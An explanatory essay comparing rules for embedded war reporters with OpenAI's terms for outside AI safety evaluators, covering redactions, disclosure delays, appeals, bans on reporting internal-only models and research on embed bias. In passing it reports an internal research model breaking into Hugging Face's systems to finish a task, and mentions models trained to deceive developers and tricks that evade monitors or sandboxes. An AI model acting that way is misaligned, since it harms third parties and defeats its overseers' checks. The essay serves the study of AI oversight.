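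Both organisations may also tell readers about the restrictions. Apollo Research can explain the effect of any redaction, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and describes as an essential part of the pilot. Transluce can disclose OpenAI's restrictions if they "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions, which excludes smaller cuts. Transluce will also report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and what difference this made, following AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for evaluators' working conditions.

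Apollo complained publicly within three weeks of announcing the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, had accused OpenAI of treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quotes it, had promised Apollo access in the first stage to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The access Meinke described is narrower, though OpenAI could argue that "selected" left the choice to the company.

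The complaint is about access, not redaction, but it shows that an assessor can criticise its host during the work. This is better than a footnote months later because OpenAI still has time to widen access.

### Time to fix faults

OpenAI also wants time between learning of a finding and seeing it published. The seven principles for outside assessments that it published in September would give developers time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Its November protocols accordingly provide for "responsible disclosure periods".

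The phrase comes from software security, where researchers report flaws privately before making them public. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally gives a manufacturer 90 days to fix a flaw and publishes it if it hasn't been fixed by then. Keeping the flaw private in the meantime protects users, while the deadline puts pressure on the manufacturer, which can't keep a flaw secret by leaving it unfixed.

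A period with no fixed end would remove that pressure. Many findings about AI also have no clear point of resolution, as a software flaw does when it is patched. Engineers can turn on a missing monitor in an afternoon, but if training has taught a model to deceive its developer, the fix may require another training run, or there may be no known fix. A company could honestly say for months that it was still working on the problem.

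Other findings don't need a disclosure period. If an evaluator discovers that a company's tests were weaker than the company had claimed, publishing this will not usually help an attacker. The company might want time to improve the tests before publication, but the public would rely on the false claim in the meantime and learn of the problem only when it was no longer a reason to worry about the current model. The Pentagon's embargo rule is a good guide because it allowed a delay only while publication would endanger an operation.

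### Who has the last word

Under Transluce's terms, disagreements about redactions go first to its contact at OpenAI. Transluce can then take them to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. It can also approach the committee directly. Transluce doesn't say who decides if it still refuses a redaction after these appeals. OpenAI has only a right to "request" cuts, which suggests that Transluce could decline, but everyone who hears an appeal belongs to OpenAI or its foundation. EconoTimes has described the similar clause in Apollo's terms as letting OpenAI "remove" information.

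The committee will get the unredacted report whatever happens to the public version. This improves on the 2003 rules, which gave no one a right to see what a reporter had cut. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can stop the release of a model, and a finding the public never reads could still lead it to do so.

Critics doubt the committee's independence. *OpenAI Report Card*, a website that grades the company on its restructuring promises, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. One of the two who don't is Zico Kolter, a computer science professor who became the committee's chair in 2024. The overlap is therefore less of a reason to doubt the chair's independence than that of the board as a whole, which appointed the committee.

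The directors also have a legal duty that may help an evaluator. When deciding safety and security matters, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone, and not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, calls this the most important concession that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained. If the duty applies to redactions, the committee could not approve a cut merely to protect the share price. It is uncertain whether settling a dispute over the wording of an outside report counts as a safety decision, and no such dispute has yet become public.

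Reporters' appeals also ended inside the host organisation, the Pentagon. But reporters could usually send a story first and argue afterwards, and officers could not confiscate it, whereas evaluators have to wait for the argument to end before they can publish.

### An unfavourable finding in the logs

An observer may find that the host has told the public something untrue, and that the best proof is in the host's confidential logs. In Iraq, headquarters might have announced that soldiers fired warning shots before killing the people in a car, when the unit's log records no warning. OpenAI might have said that a monitor was watching its agents throughout a training run, when the logs show that it was off for nine days.

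Under the American rules, an embedded reporter who had seen the shooting or interviewed the soldiers could report it the next day without mentioning the log. The reporter could name the soldiers if they consented, since all interviews were on the record. If the reporter had seen the log under a security review agreement, an officer could ask the reporter to remove the unit's position or accept a short embargo, but could not change the conclusion. If the log was classified, the reporter should never have seen it, and the Pentagon might call the editor. In most of these cases, the public would learn within days that headquarters was wrong and who said so.

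A reporter embedded with British forces would give the same story to an officer first. A fair-minded officer would remove the position and approve the rest, and the public would learn the same thing a little later. An officer who considered the whole log sensitive could remove the proof, leaving only a soldier's word against the official statement. The officer might even hold the story, and the reporter could not properly send it without clearance. If the broadcaster followed the BBC's guidelines, viewers would at least know that the army had checked the report.

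At OpenAI, Apollo would include the finding in a report due after weeks or months of work. The company would read the draft and could ask Apollo to remove the log entries, the monitor's name and the dates, which are all confidential. It could not ask Apollo to drop the finding just because it was unfavourable. Apollo would publish its conclusion, probably in general terms, and explain that some of the evidence was missing. The public would learn that a monitor had failed and that the company's statement was wrong. It might not learn how long the failure lasted, and so whether it was a brief fault or serious neglect.

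The result under Transluce's terms would be similar, except that the committee would definitely receive the log entries. But if the logs concerned a model that OpenAI used only internally, Transluce could not publish any results about it. The terms METR accepted in June were stricter still, because OpenAI could have blocked the whole conclusion for relying on non-public information. METR might then have published a report on the model's other abilities, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that a monitor had failed.

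OpenAI's pilot terms are stricter on prior review than the American rules of 2003, because the company sees every report, while the Pentagon saw only those by reporters who had agreed to review in exchange for access to sensitive information. The British rules resemble OpenAI's terms on prior review, but OpenAI can make cuts for commercial reasons as well as security ones. OpenAI's terms give observers more freedom to disclose cuts than either country's rules gave reporters. The American rules didn't stop a reporter from mentioning a security review, but they didn't guarantee the right to explain how it had changed the story.

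### Is the stricter review justified?

OpenAI's strongest reason for reviewing reports is that it shows assessors confidential material. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, wrote on X that assessors were getting "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models", NPR reported. If they could publish everything they saw, the company would show them less. METR, which has the most experience of these reviews, accepts this reasoning and calls it "very reasonable" for developers to check outside reports for accidental disclosures.

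Review before publication also carries a risk for evaluators. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes a "mutual privacy problem", in which a developer and an evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may want to hide its test questions, for instance, because a developer that knew them could train a model to pass. An advance copy of a report can reveal some of the evaluator's methods to the developer.

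Security justifies some redactions. Publishing the exact setting that switches off a monitor would help an attacker, and might help a future model trained on the report. A reader who wants to know whether the company is careful usually needs to know only that the flaw existed, how long it lasted and whether anyone noticed.

Trade secrets deserve less deference. A rival could learn something from a description of how OpenAI trains its models, and that would hurt the company. But the company decides what to call a trade secret, and the most embarrassing facts about a training run may be the hardest to separate from the method. The public has a much greater interest in knowing that a reward encouraged deception than in knowing the reward's exact formula, and a careful report can usually disclose the problem without the formula.

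Slower publication matters less for evaluators than it did for reporters in Iraq, who had daily deadlines. A two-week review adds little time to a four-month assessment. An open-ended delay is more serious, because OpenAI may have replaced the model before anyone reads the assessment.

With two changes to the terms, the company could still review the report for most of its legitimate reasons. The first is a fixed publication date, which the company could postpone only for a finding that would help an attacker. The second is an arbiter from outside OpenAI and its foundation, bound to secrecy, who could read the unredacted report and decide which cuts were necessary. The company would have to trust that person with its secrets, but it has already agreed to trust the assessors with many of them.

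## Rules on what may not be reported: unit locations, future operations and unreleased models

An outside arbiter would need some agreement on which facts deserve protection. The Pentagon's 2003 ground rules listed 14 kinds of information that embeds could publish and 19 that they couldn't. The terms that OpenAI's assessors have described use much broader categories, such as "non-public information".

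### The Pentagon's two lists

The only reason the Department of Defense gave for the bans was that publication "could jeopardize operations and endanger lives". It did not mention the military's reputation.

Much of the permitted list consists of vaguer versions of the banned facts. Embeds could give a force's approximate strength, but not the exact number of troops in any unit smaller than a corps or a Marine expeditionary force (each had tens of thousands of people). They could say that an air raid had started from land, but not name the base. They could report the date, place and result of a past mission in general terms. They could also publish the number of combat flights, the code names of operations, the names and home towns of units, and the names of soldiers who consented. The News Media & The Law's *Ground rules outline dos and don'ts for embeds* (2003) reprinted both lists that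 spring, so readers could look up what reporters had agreed to leave out.

The ban on exact locations was meant to stop an enemy from finding and shelling a unit. It covered pictures too, because a recognisable bridge behind a reporter can give away a position. An enemy could use exact figures for tanks, guns, trucks or even water supplies to work out what a unit could do and how long it could keep going. A total for a whole corps is much less useful to an enemy, because the troops may be spread over a large area.

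Reporters could not reveal future operations because an attack depends partly on surprise. In the Falklands War, the BBC World Service reported that British paratroopers were close to Goose Green the day before they attacked it, and their commander was furious. The information had apparently come from London, not from the reporters travelling with the troops. Historians still disagree about whether the broadcast affected the Argentine defence. The 2003 rules also covered postponed and cancelled operations, because a postponed attack is still a future one and a cancelled one shows what a commander wanted to do and might try again.

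Embeds could not describe how a camp protected itself, except for measures that anyone could see. They also could not report how well the enemy's fire, camouflage and deception were working. The Falklands War helps explain this second rule. Many Argentine bombs hit British ships without exploding because the pilots dropped them too low for the fuses to arm. British commanders complained when news reports mentioned this, since Argentina could adjust the fuses.

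The rules on casualties protected families more than operations. Reporters had to wait before identifying casualties so that families would not learn of a death from television. To interview or photograph a patient in a military hospital, they needed permission from a doctor or the facility commander, as well as the patient's informed consent. They could not show a prisoner's recognisable face or name tag, and the department made all access to prisoners subject to the Geneva Conventions.

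A few of the bans could also hide mistakes. Embeds could not publish the rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may open fire, because an enemy could exploit them. But after soldiers killed a family at the checkpoint near Najaf, the public had good reason to ask what their orders had been, and an embed could report the shooting but not the orders. The list sets no end date for this ban or for the ban on reporting cancelled operations, even those a commander cancelled because the plan was bad.

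### Geraldo Rivera's map

In late March 2003, Geraldo Rivera of Fox News broke several of these rules in one live broadcast. While travelling with the 101st Airborne Division, he drew a map in the sand showing where the unit was in relation to Baghdad and where it would go next.

The military accused Rivera of giving away operational information and said he would have to leave Iraq. Rivera at first dismissed the story as a lie spread by former colleagues at NBC. Fox and the Pentagon then agreed that he would go. He apologised and carried on reporting from Kuwait.

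Rivera could have given viewers most of the story within the rules by naming the division and its home base in Kentucky, saying roughly how big the force was, and describing in general terms where it had already fought. The map broke the rules by showing where the unit was and where it was going.

It is less clear how much harm the map could have done. Nobody could aim artillery by a sketch in the sand, and the military never publicly linked a casualty to the broadcast. Knowing the unit's next move would have been more useful, at least to an Iraqi commander who could still respond. By 9 April, American troops were in central Baghdad and the map was of no use to anyone. The rule would have kept the public waiting less than two weeks for the same facts, and even a modest reduction in the danger to soldiers justifies that delay.

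### Comparable secrets at an AI company

AI companies also have plans, defences and people to protect, but much of their concern is commercial. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over evaluators' publications because they worried about trade secrets.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its earlier contracts with outside testers. One defines confidential information as anything about the company's business, finances, products, customers, technology or research that a tester learns through the work. It also covers the tester's own results and the terms of the contract, so a tester would need the company's permission even to tell readers what the clause covered. The 2026 pilots are more open about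 terms, which Apollo Research and Transluce have been able to describe.

The military and commercial secrets can be matched roughly as follows.

| Banned in 2003 | When the secret goes stale | Nearest AI equivalent | When the secret goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact locations | When the unit moves, often within days | System architecture | When rivals catch up or the company drops the design; possibly never |
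| Protective measures that are not in plain view | When the unit leaves or changes them | Security details, such as a flaw in a sandbox | When the company fixes the flaw |
| How well the enemy's deception works | When the enemy finds out or changes its methods | Which tricks get past the company's monitors | When the monitors can catch them |
| Future operations | When the operation begins | Unreleased models and training plans | On release; never, if a model stays internal |
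| Casualties' identities | After 72 hours, or once the family knows | User data | Never, unless the user consents |

System architecture is the design of a model and the software around it. A company may reuse parts of that design in later models, so the secret can stay valuable long after the first model is obsolete, unlike a soldier's grid reference, which loses its value once the soldier moves.

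The need to protect user data, unlike the need to withhold a casualty's name, has no natural end. Transluce will receive many transcripts from earlier training and testing runs, and these could contain personal details. Its published terms have no separate rule for user data, which would presumably count as "other non-public information", a category that also covers information that embarrasses the company. The Pentagon had a separate rule for the wounded, which required their consent. A similar rule for users would be clearer, and it would stop a company from using their privacy as a reason to cut something else.

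The published AI terms also lack an equivalent of the Pentagon's list of facts that embeds could always report. An embed who disagreed with an officer about reporting approximate casualty figures could cite that list, but an assessor who wants to report the approximate size of a training run has no such list to cite.

### The model that never comes out

OpenAI's 2025 contracts treat a model awaiting release much as the Pentagon treated an attack. They define a model as "non-public" if the company hasn't released it by the tester's proposed publication date. Once customers can use the model, that objection to publishing no longer applies. Under another excerpt, protection for ordinary confidential information ends two years after disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected as long as they remain trade secrets.

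A two-year limit is better than none, but two years is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra less than two years apart, so a warning about how it trained GPT-5 could have reached the public after GPT-6 Astra was in use.

The limit on Transluce is harder to defend. Its staff will work with at least one internal-only model and can read the model's raw reasoning, yet the agreement bars them from publishing any results about internal-only models. The public may never see results about such a model unless OpenAI releases it. The restriction should presumably end then, though Transluce's summary doesn't mention this.

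This is a large omission, because an internal-only research model carried out much of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce had examined that model in June, under its present terms, and found that it would break into other people's systems to finish a task, OpenAI and the safety committee of its foundation's board would have received the finding, but Hugging Face would not.

The 2003 list has one fairly close parallel, a ban on reporting information about special operations units and their methods. It also had no end date, so an embed who saw such a unit at work might never have been able to describe it. But these units were a small part of the invasion, and reporters could write about the rest of the army. A company's internal-only models, by contrast, may include its most capable ones.

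The restriction could also give a company a reason to leave a badly behaved model unreleased, because assessors could not then publish results about it. This incentive is probably weak for an important model, which the company wants to sell. It is stronger for research models that the company never meant to sell, which may also have looser safeguards.

### Quoting soldiers and quoting employees

The Department of Defense put all interviews with service members on the record. Aircrew had to finish a mission before giving an interview, and soldiers had to avoid the banned subjects. Otherwise, a reporter could quote a soldier without asking the army to confirm what he said. William Branigin, for example, could print what a captain had shouted at the Najaf checkpoint without first getting confirmation from headquarters.

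On-the-record interviews help readers judge a claim by showing where it came from, but they can also make people careful about what they say. In July 2003, soldiers in Fallujah complained on camera to ABC News about repeated delays in sending them home, and one said he would ask for Donald Rumsfeld's resignation. General John Abizaid, the head of Central Command, responded that nobody in uniform was free to disparage the Secretary of Defense, and that commanders might discipline the men. The on-the-record rule protected the reporter's right to quote the soldiers, but it gave them no protection from discipline.

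Apollo Research works under a very different rule at OpenAI. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, it can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI officially confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions.

OpenAI also controls which employees can speak freely to Apollo's assessors. NPR reported that if an employee who is not on OpenAI's pre-approved list approaches them, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Such an employee therefore can't privately tell Apollo a story that is awkward for OpenAI unless Apollo breaks its terms.

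There is a reasonable case for attestation, since one engineer may know only part of a system or may repeat gossip about another team. A formal statement from the company is also stronger evidence than an anonymous remark, and the company will be accountable if it is false. NPR quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors have a process for getting statements about things they learn informally.

The company can refuse to confirm something true. Apollo can sometimes work around a refusal with its own evidence. If an engineer says that a test failed, Apollo can look for the result or run the test again, provided its access extends that far. But if a researcher says that managers dropped a test because it would have delayed a launch, the only record of the decision may be in the company's Slack messages, which the assessors can't read. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined an attestation, but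 readers would learn much less from that than from the researcher's account.

Interviews are most valuable for this kind of fact. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Under Apollo's terms, a conversation may still show assessors where to look, but they can't use it as public evidence without further proof or the company's signature.

Newspapers have a simpler way to handle unreliable sources. They put the claim to the organisation concerned, give it time to reply, and publish both. OpenAI could have a week to correct a factual error or show that a statement would reveal a real secret. Apollo would then decide whether the employee was credible enough to quote. This would keep most of the benefit of attestation without giving the company a veto over testimony about its own conduct.

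### How dangerous is disclosure?

The Pentagon's list is based on a claim that reporting certain information would cause harm, and an AI company's restrictions should be too. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is one of the more systematic attempts to assess the dangers of giving outside evaluators access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert work with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project.

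Their Access–Risk Matrix is a large table. Its rows are things an evaluator might reach, such as a model's answers, its internal workings or its training data. Its columns are things that could go wrong, such as theft of the model or a way round its safeguards. A high rating means that the access is the main route to the harm, and that without it an attack would be much harder. A medium rating means that the access helps without being the main route, and a low one that it contributes little or indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

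| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Bypassing its safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Internal workings, to read | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Internal workings, to change | Medium | Not rated | High | Medium |
| Training data and methods | Not rated | High | Low | High |
| Test data and results | Not rated | Medium | Medium | High |

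Hurel and colleagues consider permission to change a model's internal workings the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could use it to plant a hidden fault or remove safeguards. They rate ordinary questioning of the model, and access to test data and results, as the least dangerous overall. They add that even low-risk access can help an attacker prepare a more serious attack. For example, an attacker could use a company's list of the threats it fears most to choose a target.

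Some of these dangers are well established. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Of the study's examples, this comes closest to the feared case, in which trusted outsiders lose control of something valuable they were given. The study's researchers acknowledge that other threats are hypothetical and call their own ratings indicative.

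The matrix measures the risk of giving people access, which differs from the risk of letting them publish. A published description of how LLaMA behaves does not let anyone download the model. Someone who steals an evaluator's password may get the training data, but someone who reads the evaluator's report gets only what the evaluator chose to include. A high risk rating for access to a model's internal workings is therefore a good reason to require secure laptops and expiring passwords, but it is little help in deciding whether the public should learn what the evaluator found.

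The row on test results is the most relevant to publication. Accidental exposure is rated high because sensitive findings and methods could leak, but the harms that might follow are rated only medium or low. Details call for caution because an attacker could learn where a model's safeguards are weak, and a rival could learn something about its abilities.

The study's recommended controls fit this reading. They include screening staff, logging evaluators' sessions, destroying data afterwards and coordinating the disclosure of dangerous capabilities, but not a ban on publishing results about unreleased models.

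### Which bans carry over

Secrecy is justified for unfixed security flaws, such as a working way out of OpenAI's sandbox or a prompt that gets past a monitor, much as it is for a unit's location. That justification ends once the company has fixed the flaw. User data deserves protection for longer, but an assessor can nearly always remove the details that identify a user and keep the finding in the report.

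The Pentagon's practice of permitting reports in "general terms" would work well for architecture and training methods. Hurel and colleagues describe methods, data pipelines and alignment techniques as a blueprint for rebuilding a model's abilities. A hostile state or criminal group could use such a blueprint to build a similar model without safeguards, which would endanger the public as well as OpenAI's revenue. But the blueprint would have to be detailed to be useful. METR's figures for how often monitors catch bad behaviour, for example, are important to readers and would not help anyone copy a model.

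The resemblance between training plans and future military operations is fairly superficial. If a rival learns that OpenAI will start a large training run in March, OpenAI may lose some of its lead, but the disclosure is unlikely to get anyone killed. An evaluator barred from discussing these plans also can't confirm a slowdown, which Dario Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to do. The evaluator could leave out the date and the method and still report whether the company had kept its promise to slow down.

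The ban on results about internal-only models mainly protects the developer. It covers conclusions as well as details, has no end date if the model is never released, and applies where outside checking is weakest. OpenAI's conduct also undermines the case for the ban. After the Hugging Face attack, the company described how an unreleased model had behaved, what it had exploited and which safeguards had been off, without publishing the model's design. If OpenAI can write such an account safely, Transluce could too, with the same details removed.

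## Whether closeness to the host changes the report

An observer may soften a report even if no rule or reviewer requires it. A reporter who has lived with a platoon for three weeks may not want to embarrass it, and an evaluator who comes to like the engineers at the next desk may feel the same reluctance. Before the invasion of Iraq, some commentators compared embedded reporters to hostages who come to side with their captors.

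Several groups of researchers later tested this fear by comparing embeds' work with that of other reporters. Critics usually called the problem "bias", which could mean that embeds wrote more warmly about soldiers, chose different subjects and sources, or got more facts wrong. There is strong evidence that embeds covered different subjects and used different sources, and some evidence that they wrote slightly more warmly. There is hardly any evidence about their accuracy.

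### Tone towards the soldiers

Michael Pfau, a communication professor at the University of Oklahoma, expected embedded journalists to bond with their units. He reasoned that people who confide in each other come to like each other, and that danger speeds this up because people under fire must trust one another quickly. Newcomers also pick up the values of the organisation they live in. One correspondent admitted, "We absolutely want our unit to be successful."

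Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, in *Embedding Journalists in Military Combat Units*, tested the idea on 291 articles from the *New York Times*, *Washington Post*, *Los Angeles Times* and *Chicago Tribune*. The articles covered the first five days of the Gulf War ground offensive in 1991, American operations in Afghanistan in 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Coders rated each article's tone towards the military, how trustworthy it made the soldiers look, and how "episodic" it was, meaning how far it dealt with particular events instead of the wider war. Haigh, Pfau and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of Embedded and Nonembedded Print Coverage of the U.S. Invasion*, used similar ratings for 452 articles from the same newspapers, some from the invasion and others from November 2004, during the battle of Fallujah.

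| Average rating | Scale | Embedded | Not embedded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, Pfau and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 4.27 | 3.42 |
| Tone, Haigh and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 4.48 | 4.13 |
| Trust in soldiers, Pfau and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 4.66 | 3.92 |
| Trust in soldiers, Haigh and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 4.68 | 4.15 |
| Episodic framing, Pfau and colleagues | 1 to 5 | 4.56 | 2.82 |
| Episodic framing, Haigh and colleagues | 1 to 7 | 4.42 | 3.29 |

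The earlier study's larger gap in tone is hard to interpret because the comparison seems to mix articles from three wars. The study includes 156 non-embedded articles but only 128 articles in total from Iraq in 2003, so at least 28 of the non-embedded ones must come from the earlier wars. Some "embedded" articles probably do too. If all 94 embedded articles rated for tone had come from 2003, the other 26 rated articles from that war would have needed to average about 1.6 to produce its overall average of 3.70, and no group in the study scored anywhere near that low.

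The 2006 study covered only Iraq, where the gap in tone was smaller, at about a third of a point. Both groups were close to the neutral score of 4. Embedding accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in tone and 7 per cent in trust.

In both studies, the coders were Defense Department public affairs staff taking a course at the university. Pfau and colleagues reply that coders biased toward the military would have rated both groups too favourably and left the difference between them unchanged. This is less convincing because the coders knew which articles came from embeds, having worked it out from the articles themselves. They might have read those articles more generously because their own profession ran the embedding programme. Haigh and colleagues say that their coders did not know the hypotheses, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

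The same group also studied television and, as Haigh and colleagues summarise it, again found that embeds' reports were more favourable to the military. For another television project, Sean Aday and Steven Livingston of George Washington University recorded 5,000 hours of American, Arab and Canadian broadcasts during the invasion. In early results from 150 hours, described in The GW Hatchet's *SMPA profs analyze war coverage* (2004), their team found fewer differences between embeds and other reporters than they had expected.

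They published a fuller analysis with Maeve Hebert in 2005. *Controlling the Media in Iraq*, by the sociologist Andrew Lindner in Contexts, gives its figures for supportive tone as 9 per cent for embeds and 5.6 per cent for unilaterals. Embeds were more likely to sound supportive, but very few did. Walton's *Degrees of Access* (2008) quotes the same study as finding that embeds had one of the highest shares of neutral stories of any type of reporter.

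The choice of channel seems to have affected the tone of coverage much more than embedding did. According to The GW Hatchet, Fox News took a supportive tone in about 40 per cent of its stories, while most American channels were neutral.

British television showed a similar pattern. *Too close for comfort* (Lewis, Threadgold and colleagues, 2004), a study commissioned by the BBC, examined the role of embedded reporting in the war. According to DefenceTalk, the study covered 1,500 reports, and Justin Lewis, who led the research, said that accusations of pro-war spin by embeds "do not hold up". The study did find that most British broadcasters, including the BBC, leaned towards pro-war assumptions, and that Channel 4 did so least, so the BBC's funding evidently didn't lead to a flattering result for the BBC.

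Two other researchers, Fox and Park, counted pronouns in 16 hours of CNN's coverage from 22 to 25 March 2003. Walton reports that embeds said "I" more often than their colleagues, but that the colleagues more often said "we" to mean troops and reporters together. Fox and Park found little support for critics who questioned the embeds' objectivity. But CNN had told its embeds to call the troops "they", so the count partly measures how well the embeds followed instructions. PR Watch objects, in *Embedded Reporters' Pronouns Aren't the Problem*, that pronouns can't show whether a report included Iraqi views. The objection is fair, since a reporter can say "they" throughout and still interview only soldiers.

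Embeds mostly thought they had done well. Between January and March 2004, Shahira Fahmy and Thomas Johnson surveyed 159 journalists who had covered the war. By Walton's account, about 80 per cent said embeds had reported the war successfully, and 17.5 per cent called embeds' coverage biased. In *Embeds' perceptions of censorship*, embeds told Johnson and Fahmy that they had experienced little censorship and had not censored themselves. But people often fail to notice their own bias, and few would admit to a researcher that they had done their job badly.

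Some embeds were more candid in interviews. One said he had called the troops "my Marines" and could not claim to have been completely objective. Gordon Dillow of the *Orange County Register* accepted a hand grenade from a Marine during a fight outside Baghdad, and stopped holding it only when he found he couldn't write at the same time. Dillow doubted that any reporter could be totally objective and thought it was the editors' job to correct for this.

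A thesis by Mark Slagle comes closest to showing bonding as it happened. Slagle read 48 stories by six print embeds and found a subtle pro-military slant that grew stronger as the war went on. Growing friendship would produce that pattern, but so would a war that was going well for the Americans. Haigh and colleagues found that coverage became more positive over time in their whole sample, most of which came from reporters who weren't embedded. Embedding probably made reporters a little warmer towards soldiers, but these studies can't show that friendship was the cause.

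### Subjects and sources

Lindner's own study is the best evidence on what embeds wrote about. He and two assistants collected about five articles by each English-language print reporter in Iraq during the first six weeks of the war, a total of 742 articles by 156 reporters. They recorded whether each article included any of five kinds of material about soldiers, such as combat or a soldier as a source, and five about Iraqi civilians. Lindner compared embeds with two groups of unilaterals, those based in Baghdad and "independents" who could travel around the country.

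Embeds used a soldier as a source in 93 per cent of their articles, more than twice as often as independents, and told human-interest stories about soldiers in 37 per cent. Newswatch's *Embedded reporters in Iraq did more stories on soldiers' personal lives* (2006) adds that 46 per cent of embeds' articles covered combat, nearly 52 per cent military movements and nearly 16 per cent soldiers' deaths, so their coverage was broader than the stories about brave, homesick soldiers that some critics had expected.

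Coverage of civilians differed much more than tone did. Lindner counts at least 2,100 Iraqi civilian deaths during those six weeks. Only 12 per cent of embeds' articles mentioned civilian deaths, compared with 30 per cent of independents' and half of those by reporters in Baghdad. Independents used an Iraqi source in nearly three quarters of their articles, yet they covered combat and troop movements almost as often as embeds did. Lindner considers the Baghdad reporters' coverage about as narrow as the embeds', but focused on civilians.

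Lindner also points out that embeds wrote 71 per cent of the 186 front-page articles in the sample, which he calls a striking imbalance. But 64 per cent of the print reporters in Iraq were embeds, and he took roughly the same number of articles from each reporter, so embeds would have written about 64 per cent of the front-page articles if editors had shown no preference. Editors slightly favoured embeds' work, though most of the imbalance came from how many reporters news organisations had embedded.

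Other studies found a similar pattern. Aday and Livingston also found unilaterals more likely to report civilian casualties. Embedded reporters' higher scores for episodic framing fit this pattern, since a reporter who sees one firefight will write about that firefight. In Pew Research Center's *Journalists in Iraq*, a later survey, 82 per cent of journalists rated the coverage of American troops' experience good or excellent, but only 29 per cent said this of the coverage of ordinary Iraqis' lives. By then, violence was keeping many reporters in their hotels, so embedding can't explain the whole gap.

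It is less clear whether embedding explains the lack of blood on screen. Wells (2003) reported that the Cardiff researchers concluded embeds could be objective but gave a sanitised picture of the war, because they avoided images too violent for British television. The Project for Excellence in Journalism's *Embedded Reporters*, a study of American television, found that none of 108 embedded reports showed a weapon hitting a person. It did not compare them with other reporters' work, and broadcasters' standards of taste would have applied to unilaterals' pictures too.

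Lindner attributes the gap in subjects mainly to embeds being unable to leave their units to find civilians. Even reporters who disliked the soldiers would have had to quote them. (He repeats the mistaken belief that officers reviewed all embeds' reports, but his counts don't depend on it.) Lindner's explanation also weakens the case for bonding, because quoting soldiers heavily may make them look trustworthy whatever the reporter feels about them. To isolate the effect of bonding, researchers would need to compare articles that cover the same events and use similar sources.

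Relying on soldiers didn't guarantee a flattering story either. Lindner argues that embeds' stories stayed positive as long as the soldiers did, but soldiers were sometimes very candid about what they had done. AJR, a journalism magazine, cites a report in which a soldier named Boggs described firing "quite a few bursts", after which two small boys lay dead in the street.

### Accuracy

The Project for Excellence in Journalism called 94 per cent of the embedded reports in its sample "primarily factual". Its researchers watched 40.5 hours of news on five American networks over three days in March 2003 and classed each report as mainly fact, analysis, opinion or commentary. They did not check whether the facts were true, so a false report that a town had fallen would have counted as factual. Haigh and colleagues found embeds' articles more "authoritative", but that rating reflects only how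 expert and reliable an article seemed to the coder.

Live television gave reporters little time to check anything, and 61 per cent of the reports in the Project for Excellence in Journalism sample were live and unedited. The study describes the early coverage of the grenade attack at an American camp in Kuwait. A reporter elsewhere in Kuwait told Fox News that terrorists had apparently got into the camp. A Sky News reporter at the camp then said that the attackers seemed to be two Kuwaiti or Arab nationals, possibly translators, and described their clothes, but warned that this was unconfirmed. The Fox anchor repeated the story. Within hours the army had detained a lone American soldier. Being at the camp had exposed the Sky reporter to rumours as well as facts.

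The study also repeats a list of the media's mistakes in the first week of the war, including reports of the capture of the port of Umm Qasr on three successive days and of the surrender of an entire Iraqi division of 8,000 men. Many of these mistakes involved embeds and the newsrooms trying to combine their reports. Nobody worked out how many began with an embed rather than a headquarters briefing.

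Some errors came from the military, and broadcasters made them worse. According to Newsday's *Facts in the line of fire*, which describes the Cardiff findings, broadcasters often dropped the source of a claim to save time, so unfounded military claims reached the audience as fact. Radio was better at naming sources than television. The article attributes the problem to the shorthand of broadcasting and doesn't single out embeds.

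Embeds could also correct the official version, as William Branigin did in his account of the checkpoint shooting near Najaf. John Roberts of CBS reported that Marines attacked by Iraqi forces in Nasiriyah were angry with the army for telling them the city was safe. But these are individual cases. A proper test would take events whose facts became clear later and compare how embeds, unilaterals and reporters at headquarters first described them. None of these studies did this, so they don't show whether embeds were more accurate than other reporters or less.

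### Other explanations for the differences

No study assigned reporters to units at random. Independents worked mainly for the *New York Times*, other national newspapers and news agencies, which could afford a vehicle and guards. These reporters might have written differently from a local paper's embed no matter where they worked. Some independents presumably worked alone because they wanted to write about Iraqis.

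Some embeds felt close to the troops before they arrived. Oliver North, who covered the invasion for Fox News, had been a Marine officer for two decades. On 22 March he praised a "remarkable display of military prowess" by "my marines". If news organisations tended to choose reporters who liked soldiers, embeds' coverage would have been warmer even if none of them had bonded with their units.

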